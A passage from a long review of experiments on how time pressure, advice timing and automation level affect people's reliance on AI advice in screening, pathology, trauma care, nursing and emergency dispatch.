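In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) appeared to find the opposite. Their participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Those who had more time for the final answer were more likely to follow the AI.

Anchoring can explain both results. On the standard psychological account, people start from the first answer they have and adjust it until they reach something plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry stop sooner and stay closer to where they started, which is the AI's answer with AI-before and their own with AI-after. In the formula, time pressure raises β in one case and γ in the other.

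Haste would then lead people to accept too much wrong advice with AI-before and to reject too much right advice with AI-after. If the AI is usually more accurate than the person, a team that uses AI-after but allows only a moment to reconsider may lose most of the AI's benefit.

A simpler explanation for Cao and colleagues' finding is that people with very little time may not manage to weigh the AI's suggestion, so they keep their first answer by default. When Swaroop and colleagues added timers, overreliance in the AI-after condition, where people answered before seeing the suggestion, rose slightly from 36% to 44% rather than falling. However, their timers limited the time for both the first answer and the reconsideration, so the result may mix the effects of both limits.

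In a newer experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of face photos for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Only this viewing time was shortened. Participants judged whether the two photos showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and then gave a final answer when the photos were no longer visible. They changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and in 14.8% after 10 seconds.

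This does not necessarily mean that hurried people trusted the machine more. Their first answers were less accurate, so they disagreed more often with a system that was right 92.3% of the time, which gave them more occasions to switch. People who called their first answer a guess switched to the system's verdict in 30% of cases, compared with 7% for those who were sure. A short look seems to leave people with a first answer they easily abandon, whereas the findings of Cao and colleagues suggest that a short time to reconsider makes people more likely to keep the answer they already have. For AI-after, it therefore matters whether time pressure shortens the first look or the reconsideration.

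The system raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below its accuracy alone. Its errors also led people to abandon correct answers. Accuracy on those cases fell by 44% after a 2-second look and by 31% after 10 seconds, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few for Hua and colleagues to show that less viewing time made the problem worse. They also ran a version with easier faces, which gave the same pattern but no significant effects.

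### Why drone operators and luggage screeners behaved differently

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. The researchers suggested time pressure as a possible way to stop people from ignoring good automation. In a missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

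Results differed in luggage screening. In two experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. When the aid's advice came first, time pressure reduced performance as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came after the person's own inspection, time pressure harmed only those working without an aid. Time pressure did not improve results in either experiment by pushing people to follow the aid, and the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

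In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, a follow-up with 45 novices, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) again found no sign that people depended more on the aid when they had 5 seconds instead of 10. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% under the shorter limit, mostly because participants missed more weapons, which is usually the more serious error in screening. With less time, they searched less of the image before declaring a bag safe.

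Differences between the tasks could explain the conflict. Rieger and colleagues point out that the drone studies imposed much stricter time limits. Their own aid was right only 85% of the time, while people working without it were right 88.3% of the time, so participants had good reason not to rely on it. On this view, people under pressure turn to a machine only when they can't do the task themselves in the time available. This is plausible, but Rieger and colleagues proposed it after seeing their results and did not vary the difficulty of the task or the quality of the aid.

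Time pressure does not necessarily make people defer more to an AI than to other people. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025), lay participants judged X-rays for fractures while messages urged them to be quicker. In the first experiment, they accepted advice equally often whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from other people, but they took 90 milliseconds longer to decide when the label said AI. In the researchers' model, the delay reflects caution, meaning that people wanted slightly more evidence before deciding. A delay that short would hardly matter in an emergency. The researchers did not vary the time allowed.

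### What a game cannot reproduce

Participants prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens, so their mistakes harmed nobody. They earned $7, and the best performer in each group got another $3. The experiment therefore cannot show how people weigh missing a cardiac arrest against sending an ambulance needlessly. A dispatcher who fears a fatal mistake might check the AI's recommendation more carefully, or might follow it to avoid blame. The task also counted late answers the same as prompt ones, while in an emergency a late answer may be worthless.

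The rules for each alien were new to participants and all the information was on the screen, so they had to reason through every case, whereas experienced fire commanders mostly recognise a familiar situation and act. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden part of the benefit of AI-after, which is thought to work by interrupting quick, intuitive judgements. Experts may respond to time pressure in a similar way. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathology specialists' average reliance on AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

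Errors and emergencies were also far more common in these experiments than in real work. Half the bags in the 2021 luggage study contained a gun or a knife, and the participants who treated fictional aliens received wrong or weaker advice for two in every five patients. People who meet an error every few minutes stay alert to the next one, whereas a call-taker whose software makes a serious mistake once a month has much less reason to expect one on the next call.

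### Language models and longer deadlines

Choosing a medicine took people about a minute, but some emergency work involves reading conflicting reports and defending a plan. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested a similar task by giving 393 people documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asking for an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with a chatbot available for the first third of that time, for the last third, throughout or not at all.

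With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for the others. This pattern resembles the choice between AI-before and AI-after, but on a longer timescale. Early help is useful when people have no time to form their own view, but otherwise gets in the way.

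The essays measured the quality of people's reasoning, not whether they caught false statements by the chatbot, so a faster start could still have let errors through. Participants were also poor judges of what had helped them. When Zhi and colleagues asked them afterwards to rate their own critical thinking, the ratings hardly differed between conditions.

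## Experiments with clinicians deciding in limited time

Clinicians can often form a view of a patient within seconds, which the online volunteers could not do with aliens or student records. This early view may protect clinicians from bad advice, but it may also mean good advice comes too late to change their minds. Most experiments on this are small because trauma surgeons and pathologists are hard to recruit.

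### Advice that arrives after the decision

When a badly injured child reaches a trauma centre, the team leader typically listens to spoken reports and decides which life-saving treatments the child needs. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recreated this online for 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained providers from six US hospital systems. They based 12 short cases on children's records from one hospital. In each case, participants heard a recording of the ambulance crew's report and the examination findings, which lasted about 90 seconds, and then had a 30-second countdown. The analysis covers two decisions per case: whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. One participant had trouble playing the videos, so the 816 decisions analysed come from the other 34.

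The researchers chose cases that a statistical model had rated as borderline for either blood transfusion or neurosurgery. To set the correct answer for transfusion, two physicians judged from the chart whether the child had needed it. For neurosurgery, the researchers treated the hospital's decision as correct, so a participant who rightly disagreed with it was marked wrong.

Participants had no AI in three of the cases. In three others, a screen collected the vital signs and injuries as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same screen also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment once the report had ended. Mastrianni and colleagues scripted these recommendations so that nine of the 12 each participant received were right. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. A doctor who does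 not know how often advice is right cannot tell how much to rely on it, yet in a survey of 19 physicians before the experiment, only three wanted details of the model's performance, while 17 thought such a screen should recommend a treatment.

The screen showing information with recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision, meaning the number of right decisions for each wrong one, to 1.80 times the odds with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). For the screen showing information alone, the odds ratio was 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98), so it may have had no effect. The direct comparison between the two screens was also inconclusive (1.44, 0.96 to 2.14), so the improvement cannot be confidently attributed to the recommendations. Neither screen made people slower.

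The table shows the share of final answers that were correct, according to when participants chose them.

| Support | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Participants gave most of their final answers during the report. In about half of all decisions, they gave a first answer before hearing any examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their first answers. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

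This timing makes the improvement harder to explain. With recommendations, participants got roughly 35 more decisions right than they would have at the no-AI rate, but they changed only 16 wrong answers to right ones after a recommendation appeared. Much of the remaining gain came from answers they chose while the screen still looked the same as the information-only version. Chance may have produced part of that gain, so the experiment is weaker evidence for recommendations than the odds ratio suggests.

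Wrong advice did little harm. Participants still working on the case when it appeared had already chosen 31 correct answers, and they abandoned two of them. When correct advice appeared, 66 of the answers already chosen were wrong, and participants corrected 15 of them. Because most participants had already decided by then, the recommendations worked much like AI-after. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong, because it forced a pause for thought. A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them.

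### Early advice or accurate advice

An AI system in a trauma room gets information about the patient no sooner than the team does. If it gives advice before the full examination is complete, it may stop the team from preparing the wrong treatment, but it will be wrong more often than if it waited. By the time the examination is complete, many decisions will already be final.

An invented example shows how to weigh late, more accurate advice against early, less accurate advice. Suppose clinicians alone get 60 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and their errors are unrelated to the system's. Late advice is right 90% of the time, so it contradicts 36 of their 40 wrong answers and 6 of their 60 right ones, a difference of 30. Early advice is right 75% of the time, so it contradicts 30 wrong answers and 15 right ones, a difference of 15. If clinicians are equally likely to change a contradicted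 answer in both cases, late advice is better as long as it arrives in time for more than half of the decisions. In the trauma experiment, it arrived in time for two-thirds.

The example leaves out anchoring, which would increase both the benefit and the harm of early advice. It also leaves out the harm from waiting. If a child is bleeding to death while the team hesitates, advice helps only if it comes before the decision.

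Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a system could help without recommending a treatment. It could estimate how likely a pending scan is to change the decision, how long the result will take, and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. A team leader could then weigh the benefit of waiting against the risk. Their experiment did not test such a system.

### Ten seconds at the microscope

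Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA to help choose a treatment, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. One common test needs at least 25%, and below that it can miss a mutation. Counting cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make this estimate for 20 images on their own, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. More than half had over 15 years' experience. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds. The AI was a working model making its own mistakes, unlike the scripted adviser in the trauma experiment. It was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because of distribution shift, as the researchers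 had trained it on only one of the three image collections.

On average the AI helped, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Experts with the AI and a ten-second limit therefore had a smaller typical error than experts working alone with no time limit.

At the 25% line, the same advice did less well. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert crossed the line to the AI's side. Twenty-nine of these moves corrected a mistake, and 38 overturned a correct judgement. A hospital that looked only at the average error would have missed this, although the line determines whether the DNA test can be trusted.

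The 38 harmful reversals are about 7% of all the estimates made with AI. That total includes cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so experts who began with a correct judgement and then saw a wrong prediction reversed their judgement more than 7% of the time. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. Pathologists sometimes give different estimates for the same image, so some of the 38 estimates would probably have changed from correct to wrong anyway.

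Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 percentage points without the countdown to 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this rise statistically, and with so few cases chance could explain it.

### Measuring how far advice moves a judgement

Reliance is easy to measure when people either copy an answer or don't. For a percentage, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

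weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI's estimate is 60%. A final estimate of 50% gives (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. Staying at 40% gives 0, and adopting the AI's estimate gives 1. Reacting against the advice and dropping to 30% gives −0.5.

Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

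reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that the direction of a difference doesn't count. Both formulas give the same result when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. But the pathologist who drops to 30% now scores 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, so rejecting the advice counts as mild reliance on it.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Part of the rise may be unrelated to the AI, because an expert who ignored the advice but gave a slightly different second estimate would still score above 0, and haste probably makes estimates less consistent. However, a regression that keeps the direction of each change also suggests that experts relied more on the AI under the countdown. The weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to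 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Giving the AI's advice a weight of about 0.5 is not excessive in itself, because two independent and equally accurate judges do best by averaging their estimates. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. The problem is that experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less far.

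In a second regression, experts with over 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower on reliance on the AI than those with under five, although only two participants were that junior. Experts felt surer of their answers with the AI than without it, and the surer they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. A supervisor who asks hurried colleagues how sure they are may therefore learn little about whether the AI has misled them.

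Pathologists normally feel time pressure from a backlog of samples rather than a countdown, and no patient deteriorates in front of them. The experiment is evidence about expert judgement made in haste but without the stress of an emergency.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University looked more closely at what happens when the AI is badly wrong. Their paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed charts of vital signs and laboratory results from ten past intensive-care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10.

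Participants worked with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with notes highlighting the relevant data, or with both. Neither the researchers' account nor the university's mentions a time limit, so the results are relevant to misleading advice in serious cases but cannot show how time pressure changes its effect.

Morey, Rayo and Woods write in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages compare the change in concern with how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI, so they are not error rates.

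Suppose nurses working alone give emergency patients an average concern of 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. If judgement becomes 100% worse, the gap disappears and the nurses can no longer tell the two groups apart. If it becomes 120% worse, they worry slightly more about the patients who are not in danger. The ratings do not show what a nurse would have done next, such as calling a doctor or walking to the bedside.

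Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better on every case, which is the usual argument for pairing them. Working alone, the nurses easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with. But they misjudged those same cases when shown a misleading prediction, so the pair lost the benefit of the nurses' strengths where the algorithm was weak.

The highlighted data did not prevent this, even when they contradicted the prediction. Rayo explains in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the notes had. Follow-up analyses suggested participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and his colleagues do not think participants were lazy or knowingly left the decision to the machine.

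Wrong advice did almost no harm to the trauma providers' decisions, for several possible reasons. Most had answered before the advice appeared, while the nurses saw it alongside the patient's data. The trauma providers were also far more experienced than the nursing students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether expertise would have helped in that experiment. Morey and colleagues say that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes, which seems to conflict with the result for pathologists. Mastrianni and colleagues also gave wrong advice only on borderline decisions, which people often got wrong anyway, so there were fewer correct decisions for it to change. No experiment here separates these explanations, so a hospital that wanted to limit the damage from wrong advice could not use them to decide whether to change the timing of the advice,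 the staff or the screen.

### Testing people and AI together

The nursing experiment used Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State group has developed since 2020. Testers collect realistic cases of increasing difficulty, including cases where the AI does well, is mediocre or fails. People then judge the cases with and without the tool. The testers examine how people perform at each level of AI performance, rather than reporting one average as most evaluations would.

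A good average can hide serious harm in a few cases. A hypothetical tool that makes judgement 60% better in 95 cases out of 100 and 110% worse in the other five would improve it by about 51% on average, which would persuade most buyers. Yet for one patient in 20, a nurse using the tool would do slightly worse than someone who had never seen the chart.

Morey, Rayo and Woods propose three rules:

1. Test the AI together with the people who will use it.
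2. Include a range of hard cases on which the AI excels, struggles and fails, and consider each group separately.
3. Do not rely on patching the faults that a test reveals, because other faults will remain and a patch can add new ones. Concentrate on helping people notice failures and recover from them.

Their data give good support for testing people and AI together and for keeping the failures separate, but less for the advice to concentrate on recovery. In the experiment, people failed to notice wrong predictions, and the highlighted data, the one aid that might have helped them, hardly did.

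The method is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and it needs specialists to design the cases. Most of the group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. Testers also have to know where the AI fails before they can choose the cases, and these failures are hardest to identify for the rare events that matter most in emergencies.

### Does the physician still add accuracy?

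In all three experiments, a person made the final decision. This is easiest to justify when the person is about as accurate as the machine, which is often no longer true in diagnosis.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on a system it had announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In this system, several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that the system was right on 80% of cases from US emergency departments and physicians were right on 47%. On 304 very hard published cases, the system scored 83%. Physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches scored 36%, and those who could not scored 22%.

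*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the emergency cases as common ones, so the gap is not confined to medical puzzles. It attributes much of the system's ability to the underlying AI models, whichever company made them, rather than to Microsoft's way of combining them. The gap also does not depend wholly on simulated patients. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes an earlier *Science* study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of actual emergency patients. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview, which was already old by then.

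A reviewer who is right less often than the machine can still improve its accuracy, but only by knowing when to object. Suppose a physician who is right 47% of the time reviews the diagnoses of a system that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 patients, the physician would be right and the system wrong about 9 times, while the reverse would happen about 42 times. If the physician overruled the system at every disagreement, accuracy would fall to 47%. To raise it above 80%, the physician would have to overrule the system in the first group of cases at more than 4.5 times the rate in the second. If both tend to err on the same hard cases, the physician has to be even more selective.

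The trauma providers were much less selective. When advice contradicted an answer they had already chosen, they kept 94% of their right answers and 77% of their wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.2. About 65% of their final decisions were correct, whereas following every recommendation would have given them 75%. They had no way of knowing how accurate the system was, so it was reasonable to keep their answers. A hospital that wants physicians to defer at the right moments would at least have to tell them how often its system is right on cases like the one they are treating.

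### What a simulated patient leaves out

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of Microsoft's test. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file, including the final diagnosis, answers the questions and gives test results only when asked. If the file contains no result for a test, the model invents a plausible one that fits the case. A second model scores the final diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of the first model's answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but none of the eight revealed the diagnosis.

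The test adds up the price of each investigation but does not measure time. Results arrive at once, and the patient does not get worse while waiting. A correct diagnosis that would have taken three hours of scans scores the same as one made at the bedside. Nori and colleagues treat price as a rough stand-in for delay, but a cheap blood test can take longer than an expensive scan.

A clinician had also done much of the human work before the test began by examining the patient, noticing the swelling and recording it in medical language. Ambulance crews and call-takers have to gather that information themselves, and their mistakes become part of the AI's input. A physician who adds nothing by rereading the same file may still add a good deal by pressing on the abdomen again, because the AI has no access to what the physician feels.

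The comparison with physicians was also narrow because they were internists and general practitioners. 박 notes that specialists or whole teams would handle the hardest cases in practice, which is a serious objection to the 36% figure. The objection is weaker for common emergency cases, which generalists do see, although physicians who work in emergency departments every day might have scored above 47%.

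A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee a better outcome. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would have happened to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study of real patients in the emergency department and on the wards. To settle whether physicians still add accuracy, that study would need to record each time a physician overruled the system, how long the disagreement took to resolve and whether the physician or the system was right.

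## Simulated emergencies: stress, attention and taking back control

The pathologists worked against a countdown and the nurses read the charts of past patients, so neither group faced a patient who might die during the experiment. Simulators are closer to real emergencies because a mannequin can deteriorate in front of a crew, and an automated control system can fail mid-task so that the operator has to take over.

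### How stress affects paramedics

Acute stress does not always make people perform worse. Hou and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say its effect depends on appraisal, a person's judgement of whether they can cope. People who feel able to cope experience the situation as a challenge, which can sharpen attention and movement, while those who feel overwhelmed experience it as a threat, which tends to impair recall, organisation of the whole task, and working memory (for example, holding a drug dose in mind while doing something else). If this is right, an aid that makes a situation feel manageable could help even when its advice adds nothing, and a confusing aid could do harm even when its advice is correct.

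In *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events*, LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012) put 22 advanced care paramedics through a low-stress and a high-stress simulated case. At the start and after each case, they measured the stress hormone cortisol in the paramedics' saliva and gave them an anxiety questionnaire. They scored videos of the treatment with a checklist of specific actions and an overall rating. After each case, the paramedics filled in the usual patient record.

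Anxiety and cortisol rose more in the high-stress case, and overall ratings were significantly lower. Checklist scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.12). Stress may therefore impair well-rehearsed actions less than it impairs management of the whole case, but with only 22 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in checklist scores.

Under high stress, the paramedics more often entered things in the patient records that had not happened in the scenario, but they left out no more than under low stress. Hou and colleagues describe this as a decline in recall and also report that communication got worse. False entries may be more dangerous than omissions, because a gap prompts the hospital team to ask a question, while a false entry looks like any other. Software that takes the record as input cannot tell them apart either.

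SPAR-H's stress multipliers apply equally to diagnosis and action, but stress affected the paramedics' performance unevenly. Reminders of standard steps would support the part of their work that stress harmed least, while automatic recording of vital signs would address a problem the experiment found.

In *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers*, Regehr and LeBlanc (2017) review studies of acute stress, earlier critical incidents and current post-traumatic symptoms in police officers, police communicators, paramedics and child protection workers. They describe the effect of post-traumatic symptoms on performance as uncertain.

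### Watching instead of doing

People who only watch a machine do a task are slower to notice its failures than people doing the task themselves, and tend to understand those failures less well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Hou and colleagues describe how an AI system could weaken all three levels of an ambulance crew's situation awareness. If the system monitors the vital signs, the crew may stop watching them closely and miss a subtle change. If the crew can't see why the system reached a conclusion, they can't tell when it rests on a wrong assumption. And if the system recommends one step at a time, they may lose their sense of where the patient's condition is heading.

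In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies an expert's rules. Participants had varying amounts of control over the decisions. When the system failed, those who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness most likely fell because participants shifted from actively working through the task to passively receiving answers.

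This points to a weakness in the common advice to "keep a human in the loop". A person who only approves a machine's decisions has a formal role in each one but may think about them little more than a bystander would.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to test whether the problem grows with the degree of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a machine could flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes over later stages or does more within one stage.

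Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used ranks. Its measure, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of automation degrees in an experiment:

tau = (pairs in which the outcome rises with automation − pairs in which it falls) ÷ all pairs

Three degrees of automation form three pairs. Tau is 1 if performance rises in all three pairs, and 0.33 if it rises in two and falls in one. Differences that were not statistically significant counted as ties.

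| Outcome as automation increases | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload reported by the operator | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt recovery when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The figures behind this finding are ranks, which show only the direction of an effect. A two-second delay in taking over counts the same as a two-minute delay, so the figures can't be used to calculate how late a takeover would be.

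The recovery problem looked worst when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing the action. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau for recovery was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. The advice fits the idea that active choice keeps people aware, but the average comes from only the two experiments that measured recovery.

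Across the 18 experiments, no degree of automation brought its benefits without impairing recovery to some extent. Designers had hoped that intermediate levels of automation would avoid this trade-off, which is why Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested a range of levels between manual control and full automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

### Nuclear operators who did not fit the pattern

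Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. When air traffic controllers took part, more automation made no significant difference to anything measured, including recovery. Airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, but that experiment contributed no result on recovery.

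Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators faced complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator, a working copy of a whole control room. The experiment compared four levels of automation for the plant's operating procedures. Routine performance and workload stayed the same, but situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. The effect was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors left unexplained. This may be because operators who no longer had to work through each procedure had more attention for the plant itself.

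But their summary of that experiment gives no result for a return to manual control, and recovery from failure is the side of the trade-off that matters most in an emergency. They later reported a full-scope simulator test with expert operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens and colleagues accepted in their reply that the degree of automation had shown no effect, but argued that the simulation and its measures had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

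The nuclear results are a good reason not to assume that automation dulls expert operators during normal operation. They are much weaker evidence that experts recover well when the automation fails. The experiment with air traffic controllers is the most relevant to that question of those in the dispute, but it is a single null result and leaves the question largely open.

Levels of automation were also hard to use in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had trained pilots to use strictly defined levels. Several airlines stopped doing so because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off separately, and the resulting combinations can't be ranked on a single scale. A hospital or grid company would have the same difficulty ranking a system that automates one step fully and leaves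 the next entirely to staff.

### A takeover, step by step

Suppose that software balances the flows on a regional grid, and a faulty sensor causes it to send more power down a line that is already close to its limit. The operator then has to go through four steps:

1. Notice. The main screen may look normal because it shows the faulty sensor's reading. The first clue might be a second instrument that disagrees, or a call from a neighbouring control room.
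2. Rebuild the picture. The operator needs to find out how much power the line is really carrying, what the software has changed in the past few minutes and what it will do next. Someone who had been balancing the grid by hand would already know most of this.
3. Choose. The operator can correct the input, override one action or switch the software off, and must decide where the excess power should go.
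4. Act. The operator carries out the decision and checks that the flow on the line is falling.

In an invented example, these steps typically take 1, 3, 2 and 2 minutes, with a median total of 8 minutes, while an operator who had been doing the work by hand would typically need 4. If the line will fail in 10 minutes and times vary as much as in the earlier calculations (a spread of 0.5), the operator who had been monitoring is late in about 33% of cases, and the operator who had been working by hand in about 3%. An alarm that let the monitoring operator notice the problem instantly would cut the 33% to about 24%. A display of the software's recent actions that shortened the second step from 3 minutes to 1 would, on its own, cut the 33% to about 15%. A buyer could measure real times in a simulator to find out which step most needs improvement.

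When operators take back control, working out the current situation also depends heavily on working memory, which feeling threatened impairs. Stress and automation may therefore both cause the most trouble at this step.

Practice might shorten it. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let participants experience a failure during training, although earlier research had found that such training changes how people use automation. Control rooms also have crews. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they faced the question of whether one operator or the whole crew should deal with the automation, and they found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation. If only one operator follows what the software is doing, the rest of the crew may have to work out what is happening from that person's account.

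### When the machine gives the instructions

Taking over is even harder for people who never thought they were in charge. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025), 25 students and university staff with no first-aid training entered a cubicle and found a mannequin pumping fake blood from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and ChatGPT answered as an emergency call-taker. Trained evaluators then scored the first aid from 1 to 5, based on whether the participant found the wound, covered it, pressed firmly and kept pressing.

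Only five participants scored 3 or more, and the average score was 2. Yet those who failed trusted the AI about as much (18.6 on a scale from 5 to 25) as those who succeeded (18.0). The two groups were also equally confident in their own abilities. Participants never told ChatGPT to do anything and asked it a question in only 11% of their turns.

ChatGPT's instructions varied between participants. It told 96% to press on the wound but only 72% to keep pressing. It told about half to move the victim's body and a fifth to use or look for a tourniquet, either of which can cause harm in the wrong situation. In one conversation, it told the caller to stay on the line until help arrived but then said goodbye.

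The sessions took place in early 2024, so they are poor evidence of how well a current model would give first-aid instructions. Grace and colleagues also had no human call-taker for comparison, and untrained people might have scored just as badly with one. The finding about trust is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns people who cannot judge the advice they are following. Participants who succeeded received much the same instructions as those who failed, so part of the difference probably lay in how they carried them out. A human or AI call-taker who only hears the caller's voice can easily miss that someone is pressing too lightly.

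### The disaster AI that was "39% more accurate"

Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with people in a range of simulated emergencies in *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management*. The AI made the correct decision 88% of the time and the human participants 63.3% of the time, a gap of about 25 percentage points. iHLS reported this result in a news article, *New Framework Enhances AI Decision-Making in Disaster Response Scenarios*, as the AI being 39% more accurate, which is the relative difference (88 ÷ 63.3 ≈ 1.39).

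The simulated emergencies were a web-based labelling exercise. Participants judged whether tweets with pictures were informative, what kind of humanitarian need they showed and how severe the damage was. They then judged damage in satellite and drone images. At each step they could ask for another example, which lost them a few points. Dcruz and colleagues do not report a time limit, and participants did not have to send out rescue teams or face real consequences from their judgements.

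Of the 61 participants, recruited through social media and personal contacts, 30 had been disaster volunteers, 19 were disaster victims and 12 had worked in rescue or relief operations. The rescue and relief workers were right 65% of the time and the victims 66%, which suggests that professional experience helped little with the task.

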